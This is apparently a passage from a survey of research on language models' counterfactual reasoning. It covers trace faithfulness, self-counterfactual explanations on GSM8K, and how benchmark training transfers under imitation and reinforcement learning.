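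Karvonen and colleagues mostly studied models with extended reasoning switched off. When they applied the method to reasoning models, they found that the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning trace, and that some traces misrepresented the cause. Researchers can therefore use a trace to form an explanation, but they still have to test it.

They also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that models have special access to their own workings.

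Researchers can edit the trace instead of the prompt. Dai and colleagues used the RFEval benchmark, which counts a trace as faithful if the reasoning is coherent before and after an edit and the edit affects the reasoning or the answer. Training Qwen3-4B on their causal dataset, UniCo, raised its faithfulness score on medical questions from 31.2% to 94.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from traces that no longer contradicted themselves after the edit, so the result is useful but mostly evidence of coherence. RFEval could also mark a model as unfaithful for silently ignoring a planted error and answering correctly.

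### Asking a model to change its own answer

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested whether models can give counterfactual explanations, a kind used in explainable AI, by describing what would have led them to answer differently. In one example, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, when 3.5 pounds would have made it 25. When given the revised problem on its own, the model answered 26.

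The researchers call a revision valid if the model's own answer to it matches the target. When they simply asked for a revision of a GSM8K problem, the seven models produced a valid one 0% to 13% of the time. A second prompt told each model to first identify the parts of the problem that led to its answer and then change only those. This raised Mistral Small 24B's rate of valid revisions from 0% to more than 70%, but the other six models stayed at 10% or below. Many of the models did far better on simpler tasks, such as rewriting a film review so that they would classify it as positive instead of negative.

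The low GSM8K scores combine two kinds of error. A model may write a bad revision, or it may write a good one and then solve it wrongly. The second error is quite likely because the researchers asked for the answer without any working. In the jelly bean example, the model got both the revision and the answer wrong. Solving each revised problem independently would show how often each kind of error occurs.

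When the earlier conversation stayed visible, validity on GSM8K with the simple request rose to between 17% and 86%, and Mistral Small 24B went from 0% to 86%. The correct answer to a revised problem doesn't depend on the earlier conversation, so the models probably often repeated the target they could see there.

The same thing could inflate scores for double counterfactual consistency. In the standard check, the model writes all three answers in one response, so the first answer is available when it writes the third. *Better Think Thrice* suggests using separate requests for sensitive applications, which takes more computation. The extra computation seems worthwhile whenever the result is meant to measure ability.

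### Training on one test and trying another

If a benchmark measures a general ability, training that raises its score should also help on other tests of that ability. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three datasets. CDCR consists of items from CLadder, CauGym comes from the same kind of generator as the CaLM benchmark, and UniCo has 18 question types, written in symbols, Python code and prose.

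| Training data | CLadder | Executable Counterfactuals | CaLM | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 67.6 |
| CDCR | 82.0 | 32.4 | 46.3 | 70.4 |
| CauGym | 75.2 | 58.6 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| UniCo | 79.0 | 76.7 | 70.3 | 73.2 |

Training on CDCR raised the CLadder score by about 11 points but lowered the score on Executable Counterfactuals, which uses programs with a hidden input, by 27 points. Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B also improved on CLadder and dropped on Executable Counterfactuals, by 24 and 9 points. The models therefore did not learn a general ability to answer counterfactual questions from CLadder's items.

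The drop doesn't show that they lost such an ability, either. CLadder's answers are "yes" or "no", while Executable Counterfactuals asks for a set of numbers, so the training may have damaged how the model calculates or presents an answer. The fall on CaLM fits this explanation, because CaLM covers many of the same causal quantities but often asks for a number. Testing the trained model on the version of each program that states the hidden input would help, because an equally large fall there would mean the damage is not specific to abduction.

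Repetition is another possible cause. CDCR is smaller than UniCo, so Dai and colleagues repeated it more times to keep the amount of training equal. But CauGym is smaller still, and training on it hardly changed the score on Executable Counterfactuals.

UniCo improved all four scores. On its own test questions, however, accuracy rose least on the plain counterfactual type, from 21.6% to 33.4%, while the average over all 18 types rose from 24.2% to 51.2%. Most of what the model learned was therefore probably something other than abduction.

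### Imitation and reinforcement learning

How a model trains may matter as much as what it trains on. Vashishtha and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on short branching programs with one hidden input. Some learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Others learned by reinforcement, trying many solutions and earning a reward when all the final answers were exactly right. The table gives exact-match scores, and only the first column is for the kind of program used in training.

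| Model | Training | Short branching code | Longer branching code | Three hidden inputs | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.5B | Imitation | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| 1.5B | Reinforcement | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| 7B | None | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| 7B | Imitation | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| 7B | Reinforcement | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

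Reinforcement learning transferred better than imitation to every unfamiliar kind of program. This was true even for the 1.5B model, which did much better on the familiar kind when trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning also improved results on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unstated service fee, while imitation did not.

Vashishtha and colleagues say that training by imitation failed uniformly on problems with three hidden inputs, problems with loops, and word problems. This is inconsistent with their results for three hidden inputs, where imitation raised the scores of all three model sizes they trained. Every trained model still failed at least about 90% of the loop problems. Ratings of the traces suggest that the models trained by reinforcement often chose the right method for these problems but then miscalculated.

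Zhong and colleagues found a similar advantage in theory-of-mind questions. They made small edits to stories, such as changing "like" to "dislike", that reversed the correct answer. Models trained by imitation lost about 17 and 14 points in the two comparisons, while models trained by reinforcement lost about 8 and 5. The researchers checked the reinforcement-trained models' remaining errors by hand and found that most came from edits that had left the correct answer unclear.

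Training by imitation can also improve scores on other tests. Dai and colleagues' models also learned from stronger models' solutions, and training on UniCo still raised Qwen3-4B's score on Executable Counterfactuals by 17 points. The variety of the examples may therefore matter more than the training method, although the transfer is less surprising because UniCo's examples include Python programs.

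### Shared ability or shared format

A score can carry over from one test to another because both need the same reasoning or because they look alike. CLadder and CounterBench both describe which events cause which and ask for a "yes" or "no". Training on CDCR raised Olmo 3 7B's CounterBench score from 58.2% to 77.1%. Training on UniCo raised it only to 59.5%, though it helped Olmo more on most other tests. If the CDCR gain came from better causal reasoning, UniCo's broader training should have produced a larger one. Olmo may instead have learned how such questions use words like "causes". Training on CDCR also lowered Qwen3-8B's CounterBench score by about a point, so the effect isn't reliable.

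If Clarke and colleagues did train the random forest on CLadder, its success on CounterBench is an even clearer warning, because the model would have transferred from one test to the other without any causal reasoning.

Dai and colleagues' best evidence on this question comes from a smaller experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 questions written only in symbols, only in code or only in prose, then tested it on all three. The average gain was 20.4 points in the form used for training and 7.6 points in the other two. Familiarity with the format cannot easily explain the 7.6-point gain, but better arithmetic could, because all three forms require the same kinds of calculation.

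The word problems in Vashishtha and colleagues' study come closer to testing a shared ability, since a model trained only on code has to find a hidden quantity in a story. Even so, the best evidence that abduction had transferred would be improvement on problems with an unstated flat delivery charge, which a model can't solve by scaling up the total. That evidence would be stronger if the model improved less on versions that state the charge.
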